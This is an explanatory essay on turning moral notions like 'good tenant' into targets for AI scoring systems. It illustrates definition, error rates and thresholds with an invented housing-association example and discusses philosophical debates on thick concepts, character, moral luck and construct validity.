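# Building a moral judgement of "good" into AI systems that sort people: definition, error, discrimination and rights

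## What it takes to sort people by whether they are good

Many organisations that hand out homes, loans, jobs and benefits now use software to choose among people. The software gives each person a score or a class, such as "low risk" or "refer for investigation". Some of the qualities these organisations consider are plain facts, such as an applicant's age, but others are partly moral. A landlord wants a good tenant and a benefits office wants honest claimants, and words like "good" and "honest" praise people as well as describing them. Before a computer can use such a word, someone has to replace it with a measurable quantity.

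Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program searches records of past cases for patterns associated with an outcome, then applies those patterns to new people. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues call this "predictive optimization" when the program predicts a future outcome for a person and the prediction drives a decision about them. They collected 47 examples and examined eight closely, including tools that inform bail decisions, select families for child-welfare investigations and screen job applicants. Some tenant screening tools also use machine learning to predict a renter's reliability and give the property owner a score or a recommendation, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

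Suppose a housing association has 1,000 applicants and too few flats for them. Its board asks a software firm for a system that ranks the applicants by how good a tenant each would be.

### From the request to the refusal

The board must first choose a purpose, such as protecting its rental income, keeping the peace between neighbours, or housing people whom private landlords turn away. Each purpose would put different people at the top of the list, so the board makes a moral choice before anyone writes any code. It also has to decide whom to rank. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls this the "prediction universe" and counts it among the main decisions in turning a practical problem into a prediction task, along with what to predict and what information to use. If the list includes families who are already homeless, someone must decide whether to rank them by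 the same score as everyone else.

Next comes the *construct*, the quality that the system should assess and that nobody can observe directly. Here it is being a good tenant. Dutch law obliges a tenant to behave as a good tenant, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2025), and a court hears both landlord and tenant before it decides whether the landlord has a valid reason to end the lease. A software firm needs a more definite meaning. It has to know whether a good tenant is one who pays on time, one who gets on with the neighbours, or both, and how much late rent a kindness to a neighbour makes up for, which is also a moral question. Being a good tenant is at least partly like creditworthiness, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe in *Fairness and Machine Learning* as a notion created to solve the problem of extending credit successfully, and not a property that people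 have or lack in themselves.

The firm now needs a *target variable*, the recorded quantity that the model will predict in place of the construct. The association's files on 5,000 past tenancies record rent payments and complaints, but not kindness. The firm proposes to count a tenancy as bad if, within two years, the tenant fell three months behind with the rent or drew two complaints that the association upheld, and as good otherwise. This defines "good" as "no recorded trouble", which is a moral choice even if it looks technical. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe the same kind of substitution in hiring, where an employer wants personable sales staff, cannot say how to measure that, and settles for predicted sales figures. After six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, they concluded that people negotiate such definitions during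 a project, rarely with explicit moral considerations in mind.

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare how they chose the targets their models predict. Validity, meaning how well the target captures the construct, was one of five criteria, along with simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. The data scientists commonly replaced a target that proved hard to predict with another. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the working definition of a good tenant can depend on which data is available.

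A *label* is the value of the target variable for one past case. Here, the firm marks each of the 5,000 tenancies 1 for bad or 0 for good. Even with a definition in place, the labels reflect moral choices that other people made earlier. The complaints came from neighbours and caretakers with their own ideas about noise, and the cutoff at three months' arrears separates tenants whose conduct hardly differs. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example from employment. If an employer treats punctuality as the mark of a good employee, and poorer people live further out and depend on unreliable transport, the label counts against poorer employees even if they do the job better than their colleagues.

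*Features* are the facts about an applicant that the model may use, such as income, credit history and the length of earlier tenancies. A fact can improve the predictions and still be wrong to hold against someone. Barocas and colleagues report that many US states limit how much car insurers may consider events such as the death of a spouse, even though such events can make a claim more likely. The association has to set such limits itself where the law does not.

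The *model* is a formula that turns features into a prediction, and a program finds the version that best fits the labels. Few moral choices remain at this point, mainly because they were made in earlier steps. Barocas and colleagues compare two ways of admitting students to college. A committee can weigh need, character and special circumstances case by case, whereas a model optimizes for one target, so somebody must build all of those considerations into the target beforehand. They also see an advantage in the model, because its designers have to state the target and other people can then argue with it. A committee's reasons are often hard to recover.

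The model gives each of the 1,000 applicants a *score* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of a bad tenancy, and the association ranks them from the lowest score to the highest. This step is only arithmetic, but the association makes moral choices again when it sets the *threshold*, the score above which it flags an applicant, and the *consequence* of a flag. It could ask flagged applicants for a guarantor or offer them help with budgeting, but it decides to refuse them. Among the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined, a university tool that predicts which students will drop out leads to offers of support, while a bail tool is used in deciding whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. The two may use similar statistics, but a mistake harms the defendant far more than the student.

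### Counting the errors

Suppose someone knew how all 1,000 applicants would behave if the association housed them. In statistics, a "positive" is any case that a test picks out, even if the result is unwelcome, so here it means an applicant whom the system flags as a likely bad tenant.

| | Would be a bad tenant | Would be a good tenant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 70 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 160 |
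| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* of bad tenants is 10% (100 of 1,000). The *false positive rate* is the share of good tenants whom the system flags, which is also 10% (90 of 900). The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people whom the system flags wrongly, which is 56% (90 of 160). The last two rates count the same 90 people, divided by different totals. The association can therefore tell its board that the system wrongly flags only one good tenant in ten, and a refused applicant can reply that most of the people refused with her would have been good tenants, and both statements are true.

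The gap arises because good tenants outnumber bad ones nine to one, so even a small share of them is a lot of people. If 300 of the 1,000 were bad tenants, and the system still caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag 210 people rightly and 70 wrongly, reducing the false discovery rate to 25%. Overall accuracy doesn't measure how many of the flagged people are good tenants. The system in the table is right about 880 people, while a system that flagged nobody would be right about 900.

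These invented figures probably make the technology look more accurate than it is. A common measure of predictive power, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Results like those in the table usually correspond to an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but Barocas and colleagues put a typical deployed model between 0.7 and 0.8.

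Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter test for flagging might catch only 50 of the 100 bad tenants but wrongly refuse only 30 of the 900 good ones. Let *M* be the cost of housing a bad tenant, *F* the cost of refusing a good one, and *p* the probability that an applicant would be a bad tenant. In decision theory, refusal has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). With equal costs the threshold is one half. If a bad tenancy costs the association £6,000 and refusing a good applicant costs it £500 in extra letting work, the threshold drops to about 0.08. Under this rule, the association should refuse a person who is 90% likely to be a good tenant. If the board also counts the loss to the refused household, and puts it at £11,500, then *F* becomes £12,000 and the threshold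 rises to two thirds. Whether to count the household's loss is a moral question that the formula cannot settle.

In practice the association could not fill in the table. It never sees how the 160 refused applicants would have lived in its flats, and for everyone else it knows only about the trouble that was recorded. Passi and Barocas add that when the training data and test data share the same faulty labelling, nobody can tell when the model is making mistakes. A reported base rate or error rate therefore usually measures what someone wrote down, and it may differ a good deal between groups of applicants.

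### Acting well, judging acts and judging people

"Moral" AI can refer to several jobs that are easy to confuse. A machine may have to choose its own acts well, as when a driverless car gives way to a cyclist. Machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral standards into machines, is largely about this. A machine may also have to judge an act or a text, such as whether a message is abusive, or judge a person, as the association's system does.

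An attempt to improve a machine's behaviour can unintentionally become a project of grading people. To make machines behave better, Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposes training them on data from the people who are most competent or "morally versed" for the task, selected with the help of social and psychological traits. Hagendorff recognises the discomfort of grading people this way and suggests saying that the process ranks types of behaviour or traits, not individuals. This rewording changes little if the traits decide whose data count. However, a driver whose data the engineers leave out loses almost nothing, which suggests that grading people matters most when the result affects them.

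Judging people is also a different task from judging acts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten language models which of two people was morally better, first describing one act per person and then two. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Adding up the ratings of the separate acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the two-act people. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. In all ten models, people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong outranked people with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although the sums of their acts' ratings were nearly equal. By the usual Elo formula, that lead means winning about 55 comparisons in 100, so the effect is modest. But it shows that ranking people takes a rule for combining each person's acts as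 well as a ranking of the acts. The association needs such a rule to compare a tenant who always paid and once hit a neighbour with a tenant who was late every month and hurt nobody.

The larger difference is that a wrong judgement can harm the person judged, while misgrading an apple costs the grower a little money. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) argues along these lines that systems able to damage people's rights deserve significantly more regulatory scrutiny than systems that process objects. In tenant screening, the applicant bears much of the harm from an error. US renters and others sent the federal consumer finance regulator about 26,700 complaints about screening between January 2019 and September 2022. GAO reports that about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information, including wrong eviction records and entries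 too old to report legally. The complaints show how errors can harm someone looking for a home, but not how often reports are wrong, since people with accurate reports have less reason to complain.

The verdict can also affect a person's later applications. Screening companies supply reports to property owners generally, so a false eviction record may count against an applicant at the next building too. A decision can also help to produce the facts that later seem to justify it. Barocas and colleagues cite studies of US bail decisions which found that pretrial detention itself made a conviction more likely. Similarly, if the association refuses an applicant who then spends a year moving between short lets, the next landlord's model may well rate that applicant as less stable.

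Unlike the apple, a person can dispute the judgement, at least if somebody is there to listen. Shelterforce (2025), a US housing magazine, reports that Mary Louis had already given notice on her old home when an apartment complex turned her down. Months later a lawyer explained that the owners had relied on a screening service from SafeRent Solutions. Louis said that even proof of twenty years in one place would not have been enough. A proper appeal would have needed a member of staff with the time to look at her rental history and the power to overrule the score. Wang and colleagues argue that providing adequate appeals reduces the savings for which organisations buy such systems.

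People also change their behaviour once they know what counts. Barocas and colleagues use *recourse* for a person's ability to make changes that would lead to a different decision, and *gaming* for changes that improve the features without improving the outcome they are supposed to predict. If the association publishes its criteria, it makes both easier. One applicant might pay off her debts, which may make her a safer tenant, while another might only move hers into her brother's name, which would not.

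### What a score is taken to mean

A board member who sees a score of 0.4 may read it as a record of what the applicant has done, a verdict on what she is like, or a forecast of what she will do. These can differ. Suppose she fell four months behind with her rent when her employer collapsed, and cleared the debt within a year. A record of missed payments would be accurate, but it would be unfair to call her unreliable, since the way she dealt with the debt suggests the opposite. She may still be likely to miss payments again if her new job is as insecure as the old one.

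*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) distinguishes between judging an outcome, an action and a character, and notes that an agent of good character can cause harm by accident. It treats a judgement of character as a "portable summary" of someone's likely behaviour, which is useful because nobody has time to work out every consequence of every decision. However, a summary loses detail. One landlord may tell the next that a tenant was "unreliable" without mentioning that the tenant's employer had collapsed.

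A forecast does not require a view of anyone's character. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace the idea to the astronomer Edmond Halley, who in 1693 used records of births and deaths in Breslau to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year. He could use these odds to price an annuity without knowing about the buyer's health. The association's model works in the same way. If its estimates are sound, a score of 0.4 means that about 40 in 100 past tenants with similar records had bad tenancies. With more data, the model could compare the applicant with a narrower group, but her score would still be based on what other people did.

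People who are more likely to reoffend can even be less to blame. Younger defendants are more likely to reoffend, but, as Barocas and colleagues observe, judges are reluctant to count youth against them in sentencing because they regard the young as less culpable. A board that treats a risk score as a measure of moral worth confuses risk with blame, which those judges avoid doing.

The applicant would also need different evidence for each reading of "good". Her bank statements can show whether she paid, and former neighbours can say what she was like to live beside. But nothing she brings to the interview can prove what she will do over the next two years, and if the association turns her away, it will never learn whether its forecast was right.

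## Why people disagree about what "good" means

The housing association's board could have bank statements, references and a sound forecast for every applicant and still disagree about who would make the best tenant. One member may favour a woman who pays on the first of every month but ignores her neighbours, while another may prefer a man who is often a week late but checks on the elderly woman downstairs. The members agree on the facts about both people but disagree about how much each fact should count, and more facts of the same kind won't settle that.

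### Thin and thick words

Some moral words evaluate a thing but barely describe it. If someone calls an act "wrong", a listener learns that the speaker condemns it, but not whether it was a theft or a broken promise. "Honest", "lazy" and "cruel" both evaluate and describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, an act counts as selfish only if the person gives herself some priority over others. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like "wrong" *thin* and concepts like "selfish" *thick*. He held that a thick concept is "guided by the world", because the facts help to determine whether it applies, and also "action-guiding", because it often gives someone a reason to act. A benefits officer who finds a claimant dishonest has described a false statement and found a reason to refuse the claim.

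The descriptive part of a word like "lazy" can be imprecise. "Lazy" describes a person who avoids effort, but people who agree that a father turned down night shifts to be with his small child may still disagree about whether he is lazy. "Deserving" describes even less, since people dispute whether need, effort or past contributions make someone deserving.

Thick concepts also tend to belong to a particular moral outlook. One of the encyclopedia's examples is "industrious", which seems to be praise only within an outlook such as the Protestant work ethic. Another is "lewd", which people typically avoid if they reject the sexual morality behind it. A benefits office that scored claimants for laziness would therefore take a side on how much people ought to work.

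"Good tenant" is hard to classify because it attaches a thin word to a role, much as "good knife" does, and philosophers disagree about whether such phrases work like "cruel". A knife's obvious purpose settles most of what makes it good, but a tenant's role leaves much more open because her landlord, neighbours and household want different things from her. In practice, the phrase works like a thick concept, since it both describes and praises someone's conduct in a rented home.

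### Gallie's conditions

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes about the use of a word are genuine even though no argument can end them. He imagined a championship without points, judges or a fixed season. The teams bowl at skittles, one relying mainly on speed and others on direction, height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best. They are all talking about the same game, but there is no general principle for deciding which mix of skills is best. Gallie thought people argue about art, democracy and social justice in much the same way.

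He set seven conditions for a concept of this kind, which "good tenant" meets only in part.

| Gallie's condition | "Good tenant" |
|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | Yes: landlords use it as praise in references |
| The achievement has several parts, but people value it as a whole | Yes: it includes paying, looking after the flat and living peaceably |
| People can rank the parts differently without absurdity | Yes: the two board members do |
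| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes: when more people work at home, daytime noise matters more |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use | Partly: a tenants' union would, but many landlords never meet a rival definition |
| All sides derive their use from an original exemplar whose authority they accept | Doubtful: there is no famous model tenant |
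| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop the original achievement | Doubtful, for the same reason |

Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, in which people use one word for different things without noticing. In *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, Evnine (2014) treats the exemplar as the key to the theory, though other interpreters play it down or dismiss it. On Evnine's strict reading, "good tenant" probably fails the test, and the board is confusing a reliable payer with a considerate neighbour.

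Confusion about what a phrase means is easier to resolve than a dispute over a contested concept. The software firm could drop the phrase and produce two scores, one for arrears and one for complaints. But the board has too few flats, so it would still have to decide how to weigh one score against the other. That decision involves social justice, a concept that Gallie did consider essentially contested. He found two rival uses of the term, one in which people receive what they have merited and another in which everyone who cooperates receives the necessities of a worthwhile life. A board member who wants to reward prompt payers is close to the first position, and one who wants to house people whom private landlords reject is close to the second. Separating the scores would make their disagreement easier to see but would not settle it.

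The same problem arises wherever institutions grade people. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) gives the example of medical teachers who argue over "professionalism" and rarely agree. Gallie mentioned "a good husband" and "a good patriot". He hoped that people who recognised such a concept as contested would argue better, because they would treat their opponents as useful critics. He also considered the possibility that people who lose hope of persuading their opponents will try to crush them.

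### The argument against a neutral definition

Suppose the firm asks the board for a definition of a good person that favours nobody's values. A short argument concludes that the board cannot supply one:

1. The construct is thick, so calling someone good in this sense both describes and praises.
2. Which facts count towards it depends on an evaluation.
3. Therefore, whoever chooses the facts for the machine is choosing values.

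The second step needs the most support, some of which comes from the history of intelligence testing. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, point out that "intelligent" praises people as well as describing their abilities. Some researchers tried to avoid the resulting disputes by studying Spearman's *g* instead, a statistical estimate of whatever people's results on different mental tasks have in common. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability, and that statistics cannot determine which abilities matter or what a test is for. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, but British schools later used such tests to sort children into longer and shorter courses of secondary education. A statistician could extract a similar common factor from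 the association's files, but it would still reflect what the caretakers had thought worth writing down.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues more generally that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not build a value-free system for making decisions about people. Any finite set of data fits many different predictions, so a program needs assumptions that the data do not contain. The engineer might choose these using only scientific values such as accuracy and simplicity, so Johnson adds the argument from inductive risk to show that moral values are also involved. A prediction can be wrong, and how much evidence to demand before acting on it depends on how bad the error would be. For example, the association's threshold rose from about 0.08 to two thirds once the board counted the loss to a refused household.

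The argument does not show that every definition is as good as every other. Almost anyone would reject one that ignored violence towards neighbours. The firm can also avoid the first step by forecasting a recorded event instead, such as the probability that a tenant will fall three months behind with the rent. Nobody needs a theory of goodness to check that forecast, but it does not define a good tenant. Gallie observed that calling a man wise is in a sense a prediction of his behaviour, although that is not why people call him wise. Similarly, even with a perfect forecast of arrears, the board would still have to decide whether arrears are a good enough reason to refuse someone a home.

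### Whether description and evaluation can be separated

The philosopher R. M. Hare believed that thick concepts can be separated into two components. As Blomberg (2007) sets out the analysis in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, to call something X is roughly to say that it has certain descriptive qualities and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them. "Honest" would then mean something like "does not lie or cheat" and also express the speaker's approval. The word "lewd" gives this view some support, because a person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it.

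A designer who follows Hare can state the facts separately from the values. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, describes a decision as resting on a principle of conduct and a statement of what one would in fact be doing. The association's principle might be "do not let a flat to anyone who is likely to fall three months behind". The score supplies only the statement that a particular applicant is likely to do so, and the board can change the principle without changing the model. Naming the score "bad tenant" would be a mistake, because refusal would then seem to follow from the meaning of the words. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and Reason*, accused philosophers who tie moral judgements to a fixed content of trying to make "verbal legislation do the work of moral thought", and a firm that names its target variable in this way does much the same.

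In 1981, John McDowell challenged the two-component view by imagining an outsider who observes a close-knit community with its own word for some virtue. If Hare is right, the outsider could learn the word's descriptive component alone, and so predict which new acts the community would praise with it, without trying to understand why they admire those acts. McDowell found this implausible. For example, bringing a neighbour soup, leaving her alone and telling her an unwelcome truth can all be kind, but they have no obvious feature in common apart from the concern for her that makes people call them kind. If the same is true of other virtues, no list written in neutral terms will pick out the right cases.

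McDowell claimed only that the outsider must make some attempt to understand the community's values, not that she must share them. Williams agreed that an insightful observer can learn to predict how a word will be used without holding the values behind it, if she imaginatively grasps its evaluative point. For example, an atheist can learn what believers count as blasphemy. Likewise, the firm's engineers need to know what the board cares about and why, even if they disagree with the board about tenants.

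In 1997 Hare replied that a person who cares nothing for kindness could still notice which qualities other people call kind, meet someone with slightly different qualities, and predict that they would call that person kind too. Blomberg thinks this reply misses the point because it assumes that the qualities are purely descriptive, which McDowell denies. But Blomberg also judges McDowell's argument "remarkably weak", since it depends on an intuition about an imaginary observer. McDowell's conclusion also does not rule out every way of separating description from evaluation. The encyclopedia reports a proposal by Stephan Burton that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". This keeps the two components distinct but lets the relevant details vary from case to case.

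A machine learning program is something like a real outsider, since it can study thousands of labelled examples and then label new ones without caring about anyone. Blomberg mentions an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that connectionist models of the mind, which resemble artificial neural networks, show how an agent could learn a concept whose cases share no simple descriptive feature. If programs do learn such concepts, McDowell's followers can answer that the examples already contain the insiders' evaluations, so the program has not worked from neutral facts alone. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that anyone who tries to write a thick concept as a formula for a computer, rather than have it learn from examples, has to assume that the concept's components can be separated, which is Hare's position.

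The association has to decide how far to trust its list in unusual cases. Suppose a tenant withholds three months' rent because the association has left the heating broken all winter. Under the firm's definition, this is a bad tenancy. A follower of Hare would add an exception for disputed repairs and keep using the list. A follower of McDowell would expect there always to be more exceptions, and would want someone who understands why paying rent matters to review the cases that the list fits badly. Such reviews cost more, but they seem safer when a mistake leaves someone without a home.

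### Whether people have stable characters

A landlord who calls an applicant honest usually means that she will be honest in the next flat as well as the last one. Several philosophers have doubted that people have such general traits, most prominently Gilbert Harman in 1999 and John Doris in *Lack of Character* (2002). This view, known as situationism, relies on experiments in which small changes in circumstances greatly altered how people behaved. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Among students who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had given thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal, and found an average correlation of only about 0.23 between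 one kind of honest behaviour and another. Doris concluded that people mostly have *local* traits, such as honesty in a particular kind of test, and Harman questioned whether ordinary character traits exist at all.

Psychologists such as Seymour Epstein replied that single acts are a poor measure of a trait, and that averages do better. If the correlation between two single tests is *r*, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the average of *k* tests and the average of *k* comparable ones as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.23 and *k* = 10, this is about 0.75. So people can have fairly stable tendencies over many acts even when single acts are weakly correlated. Defenders of virtue ethics, including Rachana Kamtekar, add that a virtue is a way of responding to reasons, not a habit of repeating the same act. A student who hurries past the stranger because other people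 are waiting may be weighing two duties, perhaps badly.

Both replies give the association only limited help. Its ledger holds 24 monthly payments for a two-year tenancy, which is plenty to average, but they are all acts of one kind, mostly in similar circumstances. At best they show a local trait, such as paying rent while in steady work. They are weak evidence about whether the tenant is quiet or honest, or what she would do if she lost her job. The situationist findings also suggest changing people's circumstances instead of selecting people. Moving the rent date to the day after payday might prevent some arrears that screening would not.

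A personality test would not give the board neutral evidence of character either. Hagendorff observes that the widely used five-factor model treats one end of each scale as better, for instance by ranking more impulse control above less, so it contains value judgements that its users seldom state.

### Equal conduct and unequal outcomes

Even a complete record of conduct would leave the problem of *moral luck*, which Williams and Thomas Nagel raised in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel imagined two equally careless drivers. A child runs into the road in front of one, and people blame that driver far more, although neither driver controlled where the child was. This conflicts with the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they can control.

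Suppose two of the association's tenants each leave a bath running twice in a year. One has a sealed floor, and no water leaks through. The other has old floorboards, and both times water comes through the ceiling of the flat below. The neighbour makes two complaints, the association upholds both, and the firm labels the second tenancy bad and the first good.

Judging by results often makes sense, since a flood may be the only evidence that a tenant was careless, but here both tenants behaved the same way. Williams suggested another response to bad outcomes, which he called "agent-regret". In his example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will rightly feel something that a mere spectator would not, and he can feel it without being to blame. Similarly, the second tenant might well apologise, and perhaps pay for the ceiling, without being a worse tenant than the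 first. Refusing her a flat five years later is harder to defend on those grounds.

If bad luck were random, it would do limited damage to the model. Two careless tenants with the same features would get the same score, even if only one of them had damaged a neighbour's ceiling. But old floorboards are probably more common in cheap buildings, so a model that knew applicants' previous addresses could learn to rate people from those buildings as worse tenants, even if they were no more careless than anyone else.

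Nagel also wrote about luck in circumstances, meaning luck in which tests of character a person faces. Two tenants with the same savings and habits can have different rent records if only one of them works for a company that collapses. The association would label the other's tenancy good partly because that tenant never faced the same test.

### The "good moral character" test

A defender of the association might answer that public institutions have long judged people's goodness, and that software only does it faster. US citizenship law, for example, requires an immigrant who applies for naturalisation to show "good moral character", usually over the previous three or five years. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides these applications, has more than once changed how it interprets that phrase.

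CLINIC's *USCIS Amends GMC Standard for Naturalization Applicants* explains that a statute lists acts that disqualify an applicant. Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Announces Changes to Good Moral Character Standard for Naturalization Applicants* reports that before 1990 officers treated such bars as a minimum and also weighed factors such as community service, family responsibilities and rehabilitation. Changes in the law then added more fixed bars. According to the National Law Review, officers came to accept most applicants who had committed none of the disqualifying offences.

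On 15 August 2025 USCIS told its officers to make a "holistic assessment" of applicants' moral character, looking for positive contributions as well as wrongdoing. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new rigorous standard to evaluate good moral character for naturalization* quotes a passage that lets officers count "technically lawful" acts against an applicant if they seem inconsistent with civic responsibility. One of the agency's examples is habitual traffic infractions, even though an infraction breaks a rule. Alvarez (2026), in *Applying for U.S. Citizenship?*, reports that from 25 August 2026 officers could also interview an applicant's neighbours, employers and coworkers. The law had allowed such investigations since 1952, but the government stopped them in 1991.

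The latest guidance is a memo of 4 November 2026. According to *USCIS Just Made Your Family's Benefits Record a Naturalization Question* (Lerner, 2026), an immigration lawyer's summary, every review of character must now consider whether applicants support their dependants, whether they have met their obligations under a sponsor's pledge to support an immigrant, and whether they have used public benefits.

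The defender is right that institutions make such judgements, but the example does not show that they have found a neutral definition. In fifteen months the same three words came to cover driving habits, a neighbour's opinion and the use of public benefits. A model trained on decisions from 2024 would have learned that a person with no listed offence is good, and would have kept passing people whom an officer might now refuse. Anyone updating it would have to choose between two official accounts of good character, and the old decisions could not show which was right.

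The naturalisation test also has a legal limit that a private score may lack. ILRC's *Memos on Good Moral Character (GMC) and Neighborhood Visits* (2025), a guide from a legal resource centre for immigrants, stresses that the agency's interpretations must comply with the statute and regulations, and that people can challenge those that do not. An applicant for citizenship can therefore argue that an officer has misread "good moral character", but someone applying for one of the association's flats can make a similar argument only if the association tells her what it means by a good tenant.

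### Rules, standards and labels

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A *rule* fixes in advance which facts decide a case, as a speed limit does. A *standard*, such as "drive with due care", states the aim and leaves someone to decide, when a case arises, which facts matter. The list of disqualifying offences is a set of rules, and "good moral character" is a standard. Changes in the law moved the test towards rules after 1990, and USCIS moved it back towards a standard in 2025.

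A rule treats like cases alike and lets people plan, but it catches some cases that the people who wrote it would have excused. A standard can allow for those cases, but it also makes it easier for a prejudiced officer to find a reason for refusal. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so they suit decisions that come up often in similar form. This gives an association with 1,000 applications a reason to prefer rules.

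The case of the broken heating shows most clearly what a person can do with a standard. A housing officer who reads the file can ask why the arrears arose, even though nobody listed that question beforehand. She can decide that rent withheld over a failed boiler should not count, explain her reasons, and change her mind if a colleague convinces her that she is being too generous. The label "1" records only that the arrears passed three months. A model trained on thousands of such labels can find patterns in them, but it cannot judge whether this tenancy should have been labelled differently.

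*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a related objection to Delphi, a program trained on people's moral verdicts about short descriptions of situations. It argues that debate is essential to ethics and that taking part in it requires agency, which such models lack. Current language models can ask questions and answer objections, whether or not that amounts to agency. In this respect, a human officer now differs much more from a system that assigns a fixed label than from AI in general.

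The association's score has some of the disadvantages of both a rule and a standard. The model applies one formula to everybody, as a rule would, but applicants cannot read it beforehand and plan around it. It can use many facts at once, as an officer applying a standard would, but only the facts that the firm chose as features. The association could publish the formula, which would help applicants who want to know where they stand, or it could let staff set a score aside after hearing about the boiler, which would help applicants whose circumstances nobody foresaw.

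## How a measurable stand-in replaces the quality that was meant

The score depends on a label that the firm assembled from rent arrears and upheld complaints, even if the association publishes its formula or lets staff overrule it. The firm can easily check whether its model predicts those records. It is harder to check whether the records measure what the board meant by a good tenant, and a model can predict them very well even if they do not.

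### Construct validity

Social scientists have long faced this problem because they study constructs, such as intelligence and depression, that nobody can observe directly. They say a measure has *construct validity* to the extent that it captures the construct it is meant to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this idea to computer systems that score people, and argue that many of the harms these systems cause come from a mismatch between the construct and its measure. They treat validity as a matter of degree, and say that establishing it takes several kinds of evidence.

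They also ask whether a measure is *reliable*, meaning that it gives similar results as long as the construct stays the same. Many US school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score probably reflected something else.

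*Content validity* means that a measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. The association's label leaves out kindness to neighbours and care of the flat. It also counts two upheld complaints about a barking dog the same as three months' unpaid rent, which few people would defend. When people dispute the construct, Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to at least state which understanding of it they are measuring.

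A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same construct that people already have good reason to trust. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all rated her highly, which is evidence against the score's validity. But agreement proves little if the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts only new arrests. It would probably agree with other tools that count arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that lead to no arrest.

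*Discriminant validity* requires that a measure not track a different construct from the one intended. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who judges the quality of employees by their past salaries, and so builds existing pay gaps between men and women into the idea of quality. A count of noise complaints might similarly measure how thin a building's walls are.

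A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts other things that should go with the construct but played no part in the measure. This differs from accuracy on new cases, which only compares predictions with the kind of label used in training. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes a child-welfare tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Its evaluators showed that the scores also identified children more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries later. The association could check whether its scores predict the condition of flats when tenants leave.

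*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. The UK's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. A claimant with a monthly salary of £1,000 who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so would lose benefit. Some testing theorists, such as James Popham, have objected that consequences matter but are a separate question from validity. The board would have to consider both either way.

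### Why more data does not help

If someone's height is measured many times with a ruler, some readings will be too high and others too low, and their average will be close to the true height. But suppose each measurement equals *h* + *b* + *e*, where *h* is the true height, *b* is a constant error, and *e* is a random error that averages zero. As the measurements accumulate, the random errors average out but *b* remains, so the average approaches *h* + *b*.

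Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites that found that both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A million profiles would give a very precise but wrong average height for each sex, and would exaggerate the difference between them. Similarly, if the association increased its files from 5,000 tenancies to 10,000, the firm could estimate more precisely who draws complaints, but the extra files wouldn't show whether those complaints were deserved.

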